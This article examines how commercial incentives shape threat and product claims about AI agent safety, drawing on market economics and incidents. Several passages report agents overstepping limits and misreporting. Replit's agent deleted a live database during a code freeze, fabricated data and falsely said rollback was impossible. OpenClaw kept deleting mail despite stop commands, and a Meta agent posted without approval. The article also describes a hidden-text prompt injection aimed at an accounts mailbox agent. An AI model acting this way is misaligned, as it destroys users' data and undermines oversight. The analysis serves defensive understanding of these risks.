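# How commercial incentives shape the safety claims made for AI agent products

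## Who makes safety claims about AI agents, and what they sell

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and tools to take actions, such as editing files or sending email, with limited human input. Most of the best-known agents appeared in 2024 and 2025, and a market soon followed for products meant to keep agents from doing damage. The companies that sell agents and those that sell these protections both publish a great deal about how dangerous agents are and how well their own products handle the danger. Much of what a business can read on the subject comes from these companies or from people they pay.

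### What can go wrong in a mailbox

The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards institute, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools and lets it take discretionary actions. NIST asked only about systems that make lasting changes outside themselves, which excluded ordinary chatbots. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that agents can cause harm directly, while chatbots mostly cause harm when a person acts on their answers.

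An agent that handles the mailbox of a company's accounts department might answer routine questions, forward invoices for payment and delete junk. It needs a login to the mailbox and perhaps another to the accounting system. It also reads text written by strangers, since anybody can email the company. A chatbot that a clerk consults about the wording of a reply usually has no login and sees only what the clerk pastes in. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the software trade group BSA told NIST that agents also switch between tools, which makes fixed rules hard to enforce, and retain information over time, which gives attackers something to exploit.

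Mail from strangers exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, someone could send the accounts mailbox an invoice with a line of white type asking for last month's correspondence to be sent to an outside address. A clerk wouldn't see the line, but the agent may comply with it, because a language model has no built-in way to tell its owner's instructions from other text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text it is given. SQL injection, the older flaw in the title, let attackers slip database commands into web forms. Those attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, largely because developers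 adopted ways of writing queries that keep data and commands separate. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as completely.

An agent can also fail without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to an inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting mail and continued despite repeated commands to stop. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports Yue's explanation that the instruction was lost when the software condensed its record of the conversation to save space. Yue had to shut the agent down at the computer that ran it. *Incident 1542* describes the agent as trying to delete emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds. Yue's post, quoted in Fortune (2026), described watching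 the agent "speedrun deleting your inbox".

An agent incident is broadly an event in which an agent's action, or an attack on an agent, caused harm or came close to it, though sources disagree about whether to include near misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) counts events that directly or indirectly cause harm, and quotes the OECD's separate term, "hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 487 public records. In 336 of them a generative system itself took the action, and in 81 of those 336 a real party suffered a real consequence. Depending on the definition, the same catalogue supports a count of 336 incidents or 81. One entry concerns researchers who showed in June 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking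 on it. Kumar and colleagues coded it as demonstrated because nobody had documented harm to a customer. They also warn that their counts don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running without trouble. Their employer sells agent-security products, as the paper discloses.

A control is a measure meant to limit what an agent can do or to catch its errors. NIST sorts controls by where they operate. Some are in the model, such as training that makes it less likely to obey an instruction hidden in an invoice. Others are in the software around the model. For example, the accounts agent might have permission to read and draft messages but not delete them, with a log of everything it does. A third kind is human oversight, such as a clerk who approves each message before it leaves the company. A guardrail is a narrower kind of control, a filter or rule that blocks unwanted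 inputs, outputs or actions. In the accounts mailbox, it might scan incoming mail for suspicious commands. David C is wary of guardrails that look for known bad phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly, and puts more trust in fixed safeguards that don't use a language model. Yue's case also supports fixed safeguards, if the explanation is right. The agent could lose the approval step because it existed only as a sentence in the agent's working text, whereas a permission setting in the mail server would have stayed in place.

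### The sellers

Agent developers build and sell the agents. Staufer and colleagues catalogued 30 prominent products, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, Perplexity's Comet browser and ServiceNow's agent for business workflows. Developers earn money from subscriptions and usage, so they need customers who are willing to give an agent access to their email. Nearly all of the 30 products rely on one of three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so an agent sold under one company's name may depend on another company's safety work. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to fill in.

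Control vendors sell protection for agents that others make or run. Alspach (2026), in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Tools Of 2026*, covers established security companies such as Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler alongside startups such as Noma Security and JetStream Security. The best map of what they offer is probably Zeltser (2026), in *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market*. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has built such products, keeps a catalogue of them with Sounil Yu and finds four crowded areas:

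- runtime guardrails, which filter what goes into and out of models;
- identity and access products, which give agents credentials and take them away;
- scanners that inspect models for tampering and weaknesses;
- products that secure the plugins and connections between agents and their tools.

More than a hundred products cover the data that models and agents handle while running, but fewer than a dozen help customers respond to an incident or recover from one. A company can therefore find many products to screen the accounts agent's mail and very few to restore deleted mail. Zeltser also records how central each advertised capability is to its product, and classes about a third as secondary or adjacent to the product's purpose.

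A growing number of firms sell both AI agents and the tools to control them. Microsoft sells agents and also Agent 365, which lets a company monitor and restrict them. Microsoft (2026) says Agent 365 also covers agents from its partners, and VentureBeat reported a price of $15 per user per month. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software helps companies find weaknesses in AI systems, and build it into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running agents. Customers who test an OpenAI agent with Promptfoo would then be using a tool owned by the agent's developer. Three days before the announcement, OpenAI had released an agent that finds and patches software flaws, which could reduce demand for older security firms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases AI Agent Security Tool for Research Preview* (2026).

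Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole who earlier helped define the fraud detection market at Gartner, expects security for AI agents to develop as fraud detection did. Fraud detection began with vendors selling separate pieces, such as rules engines and device checks, to companies in which nobody owned the budget. It became a proper market when buyers wanted one system to weigh all the signals and decide at the moment of the transaction. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, Care predicted that the lasting agent product will likewise decide what an agent may do while it runs. In this view, stand-alone prompt injection detectors are "on borrowed time" because larger platforms and the model makers' own guardrails will absorb them. If Care is right, the company vouching for a control will increasingly be the company that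 sells the agent.

Assessors and analyst firms depend less directly on the sellers for their income. Assessors test or certify agents for a fee, usually paid by the company that wants the result, and some also publish research. Cobalt, a security-testing firm, reported in 2025 that owners had fixed only 21% of the serious flaws in the language-model applications it tested, a finding that also gives companies a reason to buy tests. Analyst firms advise buyers and often sellers too. Forrester's *RSAC 2026* (2026), published after the security industry's main conference in March 2026, described counselling vendors on how to talk to worried customers and closed by offering Forrester's clients guidance sessions.

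The trade press repeats much of this material. The Cobalt figure comes from SC Media's *AI’s brightest promise may be its biggest risk*, which relies largely on reports from security companies. Alspach's list for the trade magazine CRN drew on interviews with vendors' executives, and CRN chose the tools partly for the opportunities they offer resellers. eWeek's *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo to Strengthen AI Agent Security* (2026) carries a notice that the site may earn money when readers click on links to its partners, and that its content is editorially independent. This doesn't make the reporting wrong, but it means a figure can pass through several publications without anyone outside the industry having checked it.

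### Threat claims and product claims

Two kinds of claim appear throughout this material. Threat claims describe how common or severe agent incidents are, and product claims describe how safe an agent is or how well a control works. Microsoft made both within a few lines of its post announcing the general availability of Agent 365. It warned that as agents become easier to create, "your attack surface grows with them", meaning that there are more places where an intruder might get in. It then said that Agent 365 "helps you take control of agent sprawl".

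Either the warning or the promise could be true without the other, so evidence for the warning doesn't support the promise. Still, a reader who accepts the warning may trust the product more because of it. Testing the warning would take figures on how many agents companies run and how often attackers reach them, while testing the promise would mean having Agent 365 watch a company's agents and checking what it missed. Fear of agents tends to help companies that sell controls and hurt those that sell agents, and a firm like Microsoft has a stake in both.

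Product claims also vary in how much they commit the seller to. "Helps you take control" is hard to prove false. Help Net Security's *Top product launches at RSAC 2026* (2026) described a platform from Astrix as "covering every layer where AI agents operate in the enterprise", which somebody could refute by finding a layer it misses. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer sellers who understand how their products reduce it. Advertising law, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces in the United States, also applies to such wording.

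### The conference floor in March 2026

RSAC, held each year in San Francisco, is the security industry's largest gathering, and AI agents dominated it in 2026. S&P Global (2026) counted nearly 44,000 participants and 600 exhibitors. All but two of the finalists in the conference's contest for young companies explicitly mentioned agents, and the winner, Geordie AI, sells agent governance. Many US government agencies did not attend, which Futurum Group regretted in *RSAC 2026* (2026). Their absence left even fewer groups there with nothing to sell.

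The analyst Schuchart (2026) took two main messages from the vendors, that agents are dangerous and need protection immediately, and that the only way to secure AI, including agents, is with more agents. Schuchart called the hype wildly excessive but added, "The confusing thing is that none of this is untrue."

Warnings that AI agents bring new security threats seem fair. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to NIST's request widely agreed that the threats are new and that worry about them holds back adoption. The respondents included BSA, which represents software makers and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

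The second message is harder to accept, because the word "only" is what sells the product and is also the least supported part of the claim. Agents may well help security teams, which S&P Global says cannot get to over 40% of their alerts on a typical day. But the same analysts thought organisations were not ready to fully automate that work, and the safeguards David C recommends don't use a language model. For example, a rule can stop the accounts agent from sending attachments outside the company without a second agent to enforce it.

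Other observers disagreed about how much substance the slogans had. Forrester found agents "pasted into" advice about identity and data security that vendors could have given in 2006. Constellation Research's *RSAC 2026* (2026) described the talk as more concrete than before, with more attention to how companies govern, monitor and test AI. CRN's *10 Cool AI And Agentic Tools Unveiled At RSAC 2026* (2026) said that the taglines sounded alike but found real variety among the products. A vendor's description of the threat could closely match its description of its product. Security Point Break (2026) reported that Vasu Jakkal of Microsoft Security told a keynote audience "We cannot protect what we cannot see" and said that organisations would need "an observability control plane". Microsoft markets Agent 365 as the "control plane for agents".

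SiliconANGLE's *Agentic security rises, even as AI value still lags* (2026) described sellers preoccupied with agent security while their customers were just getting started, and one S&P Global analyst named "Do nothing" as the vendors' strongest competitor.

In June 2025 the analyst firm Gartner (2025) estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were real. It said the rest were "agent washing", or relabelling chatbots, assistants and scripted office automation that had no substantial ability to act on their own. The press release neither lists the 130 nor explains the method, so the figure is best read as an informed guess. The count also depends on how an agent is defined. According to SC Media, Gartner requires a system to plan, act and adapt towards a goal without human micromanagement, while Staufer and colleagues' criteria include at least three tool calls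 in a row without step-by-step instructions.

Relabelling simple automation as an "agent" makes safety claims harder to interpret, as well as sales figures. A script that sorts the accounts department's mail by fixed rules has no language model for an attacker to mislead, so even years of trouble-free service are not evidence that an agent would be safe in the same job. A company that buys agent controls for such a script is paying for protection against a risk it has very little of.

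In its June release, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, and advised them to use agents only where the value was clear. But in August Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would include agents by the end of 2026, and warned software executives that they risked falling behind unless they settled on a strategy within three to six months. Both forecasts could come true. Gartner sells advice to the companies that buy this technology and, through a separate service, to the companies that make it.

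## Why sellers gain from overstating or understating risk

A company buying a safety control for the AI agent that handles its accounts usually can't tell a good product from a poor one, before the purchase or for a long time afterwards. Economists have studied such markets since 1970, mostly using the examples of used cars, doctors and garages. Their work helps explain why a seller can profit from misleading buyers about the risk.

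### Buyers who cannot see quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how a market can fail when only the seller knows how good the product is. Buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, so they offer what an average car is worth to them. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and the next-best cars leave the market too.

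In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75. Lowering the price also lowers the average quality. At any price p, the average quality is p/2, which buyers value at 3p/4. This is less than the price, so nobody trades.

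Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) compares security products to used cars to explain why bad products tend to drive out good ones. If a market has equal numbers of good cars worth $3,000 and bad cars worth $1,000, and buyers can't tell them apart, buyers start by offering $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are left and the price falls to $1,000. A software company doesn't hold back a finished product in this way, so in security the damage probably comes earlier, when the company decides how much to spend on quality. A vendor that spends an extra year testing its prompt injection filter can't charge more for it if customers can't see the difference. Anderson and Moore likewise observe that most users can't tell good security from bad, so developers aren't rewarded for strengthening their code. The vendor may do better to spend the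 testing money on safety claims, which customers do see.

Akerlof thought guarantees, brand names and licences could limit the problem. A brand, for example, lets disappointed customers punish a seller by not coming back. But customers have to know whom to blame, and Dranove and Jin (2010) point out in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* that even experienced buyers may struggle to trace a failure to a product defect. If an accounts agent leaks a month of correspondence, the fault may lie with the filter, the model, or whoever gave the agent permission to send attachments.

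Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argued that security sellers are as ill-informed as their customers. It proposed a "Market for Silver Bullets" in place of Anderson's market for lemons, in which sellers know much more than buyers. The post cited a Forrester survey, commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA, in which nearly every company rated its controls as equally effective although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The post concedes that this doesn't settle the matter, since buyers would be ignorant under either theory. Both theories are probably partly true of agent controls. A vendor knows how its filter performed in its own tests and which results it left out of the brochure, but it can't know how the filter will perform against attacks that nobody has invented yet. A seller can therefore overstate a product's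 quality in good faith, which leaves buyers no better off than a deliberate overstatement would.

### The expert who also sells the cure

The owner of a used car eventually finds out whether it is a lemon, but buyers can't judge some products and services even after using them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for these. Car repair is the standard example, because the mechanic both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair. A customer who drives away in a working car doesn't know whether a cheaper repair would have been enough.

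*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways to cheat such a customer. An expert can overtreat by selling more than the customer needs, undertreat by providing too little to solve the problem, or overcharge by billing for work that nobody did. All three could happen to the company with the accounts agent if it asks a control vendor to assess the risk. The vendor might sell it a platform for monitoring hundreds of agents when removing one permission would have been enough. It might supply a filter for suspicious phrases when the company needs a person to approve outgoing mail, or charge for round-the-clock human review that doesn't take place.

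Experts in other trades fairly often recommend unnecessary work or overcharge. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a study in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. In another study, Austrian computer shops charged over 80% more for a repair when they learned that an insurer would pay. A security manager spending an employer's money is somewhat like the insured customer.

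Dulleck and Kerschbamer also worked out when the market keeps experts honest. In their model customers are alike and go ahead with the treatment once they have a diagnosis, and at least one of two safeguards is in place:

- Under liability, the seller must provide something good enough to solve the problem. Sellers then tend towards one price for every repair, and a mechanic who charges one price gains nothing by replacing a car's cooler when a new gasket would do.
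- Under verifiability, the customer can check which service the seller provided, and the seller can bill only for that. Sellers then set prices that earn them the same profit on the gasket as on the cooler, so they have no reason to recommend the wrong one.

In theory, either safeguard, liability or verifiability, is enough. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested this with 936 participants playing sellers and customers over 16 rounds. They measured efficiency as the share of the possible gains from trade that players achieved, relative to staying out of the market. Efficiency was 18% with neither safeguard and 84% with liability, but only 16% with verifiability alone, mainly because sellers almost never set the equal-profit prices the theory depends on. With neither safeguard, sellers undertreated 53% of the customers who needed the better service,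 though 27% of sellers provided the right quality in every round.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also favours liability. Anderson compared fraud at cash machines in countries with different rules on disputed withdrawals. American banks had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

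Liability for agent controls is hard to arrange. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note that a failed treatment doesn't prove undertreatment when success depends partly on chance, and that strict liability can make customers careless. Both problems seem likely here. An attack may get past a good filter, and a useless filter looks fine until somebody attacks. If the vendor had to pay for every loss, the customer would have less reason to restrict what its agent can do.

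Verifiability is easier to achieve, up to a point. Logs can confirm that a filter scanned each message or that a clerk approved each payment, which makes it harder to bill for work that nobody did. But logs don't show which attacks the filter missed, and in the experiment, verifiability did little good without liability.

A third remedy is to separate diagnosis from sale, as many countries do with doctors and pharmacies. A company could hire an assessor that sells no controls. In a laboratory study that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, separation reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%, and the overall gain of 5% was not statistically significant. Dulleck and Kerschbamer expect separation to work best where diagnosis and treatment have little work in common. But assessing an agent often requires the same access to its mail and tools as protecting it, so a vendor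 that has already connected its product for a trial has an advantage over an outsider. The industry is also partly moving toward combining the two roles, as with OpenAI's plan to buy the testing company Promptfoo.

### What a wrong probability is worth

A simple calculation shows how much money can depend on a threat claim. A control is worth buying if

p × L × r > c

where p is the yearly chance of an incident, L is the loss if one happens, r is the share of the loss that the control prevents, and c is its yearly cost. Suppose an incident with the accounts agent would cost $1 million, and a control that costs $30,000 a year would prevent half of the loss. If p is 2%, the control is worth $10,000 a year (0.02 × $1,000,000 × 0.5) and the company shouldn't buy it. But if a vendor persuades the company that p is 10%, the control appears to be worth $50,000. The company buys it and is on average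 $20,000 a year worse off.

An agent developer can cause an equally large mistake in the opposite direction. If p is really 10% and the developer persuades the company that it is 2%, the company turns down a control worth $50,000 because it seems worth only $10,000. This also costs the company $20,000 a year on average. The break-even point is 6%, so sellers gain most from moving a buyer's estimate across it. A vendor gains little by raising the estimate from 1% to 3%.

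Exaggerating the product instead of the threat won't always work. If p is 2%, even a perfect control would be worth only $20,000, which is less than its price. The vendor has to make the incident seem more likely or more expensive (over $3 million, if p stays at 2%). If p is 10%, exaggerating the product can be enough. A control that prevents only a fifth of the loss is worth $20,000, but a vendor who says it prevents half will make the sale. We should therefore expect vendors to overstate the threat when the danger is small and the product's effectiveness when the danger is large.

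Customers are slow to discover these mistakes from experience. A company with no control has about a 90% chance of going five years without an incident if its yearly risk of an incident is 2%, and about a 59% chance if it is 10%, assuming the risk stays the same. A customer who bought the control may therefore credit it with five incident-free years that were likely anyway.

The developer could also lose a larger sale, because a customer who thinks the risk is too high may not use an agent at all. Suppose the accounts agent saves the company $90,000 a year before any losses from incidents. If the company thinks p is below 6%, it will run the agent without the control. If it thinks p is between 6% and 12%, it will buy both the agent and the control, which together are worth $60,000 minus half the expected loss. Above 12%, the agent loses money even with the control, and the company will buy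 neither.

An agent developer benefits when customers think the risk is low. A vendor of safety controls benefits when customers think the risk is high enough to justify buying the controls, but not so high that they give up on agents. Control vendors tend to describe the danger as serious but manageable, which fits this incentive but may also be accurate. A company that sells both products, as Microsoft does, earns most when the customer's estimate of the risk falls in the middle range.

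### When silence should count against a seller

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that good sellers should solve the information problem themselves by disclosing their quality. Suppose five vendors know that their filters stop 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of attacks. If they all keep quiet, buyers assume the average, 50%, so the best vendor gains by publishing its result. The average of the silent four is then 40%, so the vendor at 70% publishes too, and the remaining average falls to 30%. The vendor at 50% then publishes, followed by the one at 30%. Only the worst vendor is left, and buyers can infer from its silence that its filter is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling.

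The argument holds only if buyers can check what vendors publish. If they can't, the vendor at 10% can also claim 90%. Buyers then have no reason to believe any claim of 90%, even a true one, and the lemons problem returns. Dranove and Jin count seller information as disclosure only if an independent party can verify it, and treat the rest as marketing. By that definition, much of what vendors publish about agent security is marketing, including figures for blocked attacks when the vendor chose the attacks and nobody else can repeat the test.

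Unravelling can also stop when some sellers have nothing to disclose. Suppose there are ten vendors, two at each level of quality, and only one of each pair has tested its filter. Buyers can't tell an untested vendor from one that is hiding a bad result. The five untested filters stop 50% of attacks on average. If the tested vendors at 30% and 10% also stay silent, the average for all seven silent vendors is about 41%, so the vendor that measured 30% does better by not disclosing. If security sellers are often as ignorant as Financial Cryptography supposed, silence is only weak evidence of a bad result, and hiding one is safer.

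Buyers may also be too trusting when sellers leave information out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which one player chose whether to reveal information to another. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many recipients weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback. Companies that buy agent controls seldom get such feedback. Dranove and Jin found that full voluntary disclosure, known as unravelling, often fails to happen in real markets, and agent developers also leave many safety questions unanswered.

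### Whether rival sellers correct each other

If developers understate the risk and control vendors overstate it, a buyer who listens to both may end up near the truth. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) found that a decision maker can manage with less knowledge and scepticism when the parties' interests are opposed enough. However, the paper studied parties who provide verifiable information, and it concluded that competition isn't generally enough for a decision maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

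When nobody can check the sellers' claims, the buyer may split the difference. If the developer puts the risk at 2% and the vendor puts it at 10%, the midpoint is 6%, which is exactly the break-even point for the control. The midpoint would be the same whether the true risk were 1% or 15%. A vendor who expects the buyer to do this can claim 20% instead, which raises the midpoint to 11% and makes the sale. Opposite biases cancel only if they are the same size, and each seller has a reason to increase its own.

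Both sellers can also gain from hiding the same risk. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise Milgrom and Roberts's condition for full disclosure, which is that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. In the accounts example, this condition fails when the risk is above 12%. If the risk is 15%, the company should use neither product, and both sellers would lose a customer by saying so. The warning would have to come from someone else, such as an insurer, a university researcher or a firm that does the same work without agents.

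Competition between sellers of similar products doesn't reliably help either. When Dulleck and colleagues let customers choose among several sellers, prices fell and trade increased. But in the market without liability or verifiability, undertreatment rose from 53% to 73% and efficiency remained very low, at 13%. Field evidence is mixed. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, German car repair shops with more competitors nearby were less likely to cheat, but the density of dentists in Switzerland made no difference to overtreatment.

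Adding a second seller can leave the buyer worse off, even when sellers can't lie. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models senders who can hide evidence but can't falsify it, and finds that the effect of adding a sender depends on whether disclosing or hiding costs more. Suppose publishing is expensive, perhaps because detailed test results would also help competitors. A seller with a fairly good result expects its rival's evidence to move the buyer towards the truth anyway, so it gains less from publishing its own. Each seller then discloses less than it would alone, and the buyer can lose more from this than the second seller's evidence is worth. This can happen even when the two sellers want the buyer to believe opposite things.

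If hiding evidence costs more than disclosing it, the result reverses. A seller with bad news expects the rival's evidence to bring the buyer closer to the truth, so concealment is less worth its cost. Each seller discloses more, and the buyer always benefits from another seller. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. An agent developer that faced similar penalties for hiding incidents would have more reason to publish them, and still more if control vendors were publishing their own evidence.

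## How an agent incident becomes sales material

Control vendors often back up a threat claim with a real incident. Someone involved describes what happened, and commentators treat it as typical of AI agents. A vendor then picks out a cause that its product addresses. As the story is retold, it tends to lose details a buyer would need, such as what the agent had permission to do, whether there were backups, who confirmed the account and how many similar agents ran without trouble.

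### The deleted database

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by telling an AI agent what they want, a practice called vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the SaaStr community for software entrepreneurs, spent about 100 hours building an app with it and posted about it on X. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained on 17 July that the agent kept inventing data and reports to cover up bugs. The next day he posted that the agent had deleted the app's whole database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change.

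In a fuller account on its site, Lemkin's company, SaaStr, wrote that the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 about companies, and that it had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters to leave the code alone. The agent then falsely claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that nobody could restore it. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, and a Replit spokesperson told IT Brew (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, 2026) that saved checkpoints had reversed the deletion.

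The agent could reach the live data because Replit used a single database for testing and for real customers. SaaStr asked "Our fault?" and said it had never imagined the two would be the same. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun separating the databases automatically. He also promised a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separation would reach existing apps within weeks, without any action by their owners.

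The Stack was more sceptical of Lemkin. It pointed out that he hadn't published the exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and thought "production" was too grand a word for a quickly built test project. It also found that Replit's quick-start guide already explained how to roll back an app, including its database.

Almost everything public about the incident comes from Lemkin and Replit. Lemkin was writing for an audience, and Replit was defending a product that it advertised as "the safest place for vibe coding". But they agree that the agent deleted live data without permission and that the data was recovered. Replit had a strong reason to deny the deletion if it could, so the account of the deletion is probably reliable.

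The agent's explanation of its own behaviour is much less reliable. It wrote that it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. A language model generates such an explanation by predicting text, as it does all its output, and the agent was wrong about the rollback in the same conversation. Many retellings still present the panic as the cause.

### What later accounts left out

Some accounts soon left out the recovery. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, contains an AI-generated explanation that refers to "permanent data loss". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* reports "significant data loss", but also records that the agent's error about rollback delayed the recovery. The 100-hour figure may also have changed meaning. heise online reported it as working time that Lemkin lost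 because of the incident, while SaaStr and TechTarget gave about the same figure for the time he spent building with the agent.

When an agent deletes data, it matters to a buyer whether the backups survived. In April 2026 a coding agent running in the Cursor editor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent also deleted all the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours. A company worried about a repeat should keep backups where the agent can't reach them. In the Replit incident the backups worked, but the user needed to know they existed.

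Commentators also quickly generalized from Replit to other agents. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that the problem was a "generational technology issue across all models and companies". Middleton was drawing on experience with other coding agents and may well be right. But Replit had chosen to use one database for both test and live data, so the incident can't show how often agents delete data on platforms that keep the two separate.

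In the earlier calculation of what a control is worth, p was the yearly chance of an incident. The Replit case shows that p is above zero for an agent with this kind of access. Estimating p requires the number of comparable projects and the number that lost data, but Fortune, The Stack and TechTarget give neither. One deletion among 1,000 projects would be a much stronger reason to buy a control than one among a million.

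A careful account of the incident could still be short. It might say that an agent ignored written instructions and deleted about 2,400 records from a database that Replit had left open to it. It might also say that the user restored the data with an existing feature, that the user and the company both confirmed the deletion, and that nobody outside Replit knows how often this happened to other users.

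### One deletion, several causes

Less than four weeks after the incident, Rubrik (2025), which sells backup and recovery software, used it to launch Agent Rewind, a product that records agents' actions and lets customers undo them. Rubrik wrote that the damage in the Replit incident "wasn't discovered until it was too late", but Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July and got the data back.

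Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access, said the problem was that the agent had valid credentials and nothing checked its actions in real time. It said the deletion happened with "no human in the loop", although Lemkin was working with the agent and had repeatedly told it to stop making changes. Okta also attributed the agent's remarks about panic and a catastrophic error to "internal reports", which makes them sound like the findings of an investigation, but they came from the chat that Lemkin had posted.

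*The Replit Lesson*, published by the identity software vendor EmpowerID, blamed standing administrator privileges, which an account holds all the time. It recommended "just-in-time access", which grants privileges only when a task needs them, and warned that the AI could manipulate its own audit trails. NHI Mgmt Group, which writes about the credentials that software uses, went further, saying the agent had tried to hide the deletion by manipulating audit logs. SaaStr accused the agent of fabrication and of false claims about recovery, but its account doesn't mention altered logs.

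CodeConductor, a competing AI coding platform, made the most direct use of the case. It wrote that the result was "total data loss and user downtime" and published a table comparing its features with Replit's. In the table, CodeConductor says Replit added rollback after the incident, which contradicts the documentation that The Stack quoted at the time.

Much of these companies' advice is sensible. The deletion could happen only because the agent disregarded its instructions, it had access to live data, and the system carried out a destructive command without requiring anyone's approval. Changing any one of these would have prevented the deletion, so each vendor can truthfully say that the problem its product addresses was a cause. But a buyer can't tell from the incident alone which change is cheapest.

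Just-in-time access would have been a reasonable fix if a person had to approve the agent's request. Agent Rewind would have added less, because Replit's own rollback worked. It might have helped by making rollback an obvious option to Lemkin, who at first believed the agent when it said rollback wouldn't work. Replit's separation of the databases removed the agent's default access to live data, and a Replit customer reading a vendor's page in August would have wanted to know that the change was already coming.

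A vendor can retell the incident accurately and still recommend its product. Curity, another identity company, mentioned that the user had rolled back to an earlier version of the database. It then advised giving agents only the permissions they need, which doesn't depend on the data being permanently lost.

### An agent's advice at Meta

In March 2026, The Information reported that a "rogue AI agent" at Meta had exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who weren't allowed to see it. Its story relied on internal messages and an incident report, which are better evidence than one user's posts, and Meta confirmed the incident.

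The details of the incident make the agent's part look smaller. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff had access to data they shouldn't have seen. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

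The agent posted a message without authorisation, and a person then made the change that exposed the data. Staufer and colleagues say that chatbots mostly do harm when people act on their answers, which would make this part of the incident closer to a chatbot's mistake.

Meta had its own reasons to stress the engineer's role. Its spokesperson Tracy Clayton said the exposure would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks". Clayton also said "no user data was mishandled", which may mean only that nobody misused the data while it was exposed.

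The only outside experts named in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) worked for security vendors. Gidi Cohen, who runs Bonfy.AI, blamed a lack of "data-centric guardrails" and recommended measures including a Bonfy tool that an agent can consult before it acts. Cohen said such controls would have prevented the exposure or at least limited it. Cohen's account, in which the agent's plan "quietly exposed" the data, omits the employee who carried out the plan. To help, the tool would have had to detect that following a piece of technical advice would change who could see which data. It might be able to do this, but Cohen offered no test showing that it can.

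Cynthia Lee of Delinea, which sells products for controlling powerful accounts, described every agent as a new identity that needs strict limits, and cited Delinea's own survey. Strict limits are good practice, but if Meta's account is right, reducing the agent's access to data would not have stopped an employee from making the change. Requiring a person to approve the agent's posts might have prevented it, as might a second check on any change to data access.

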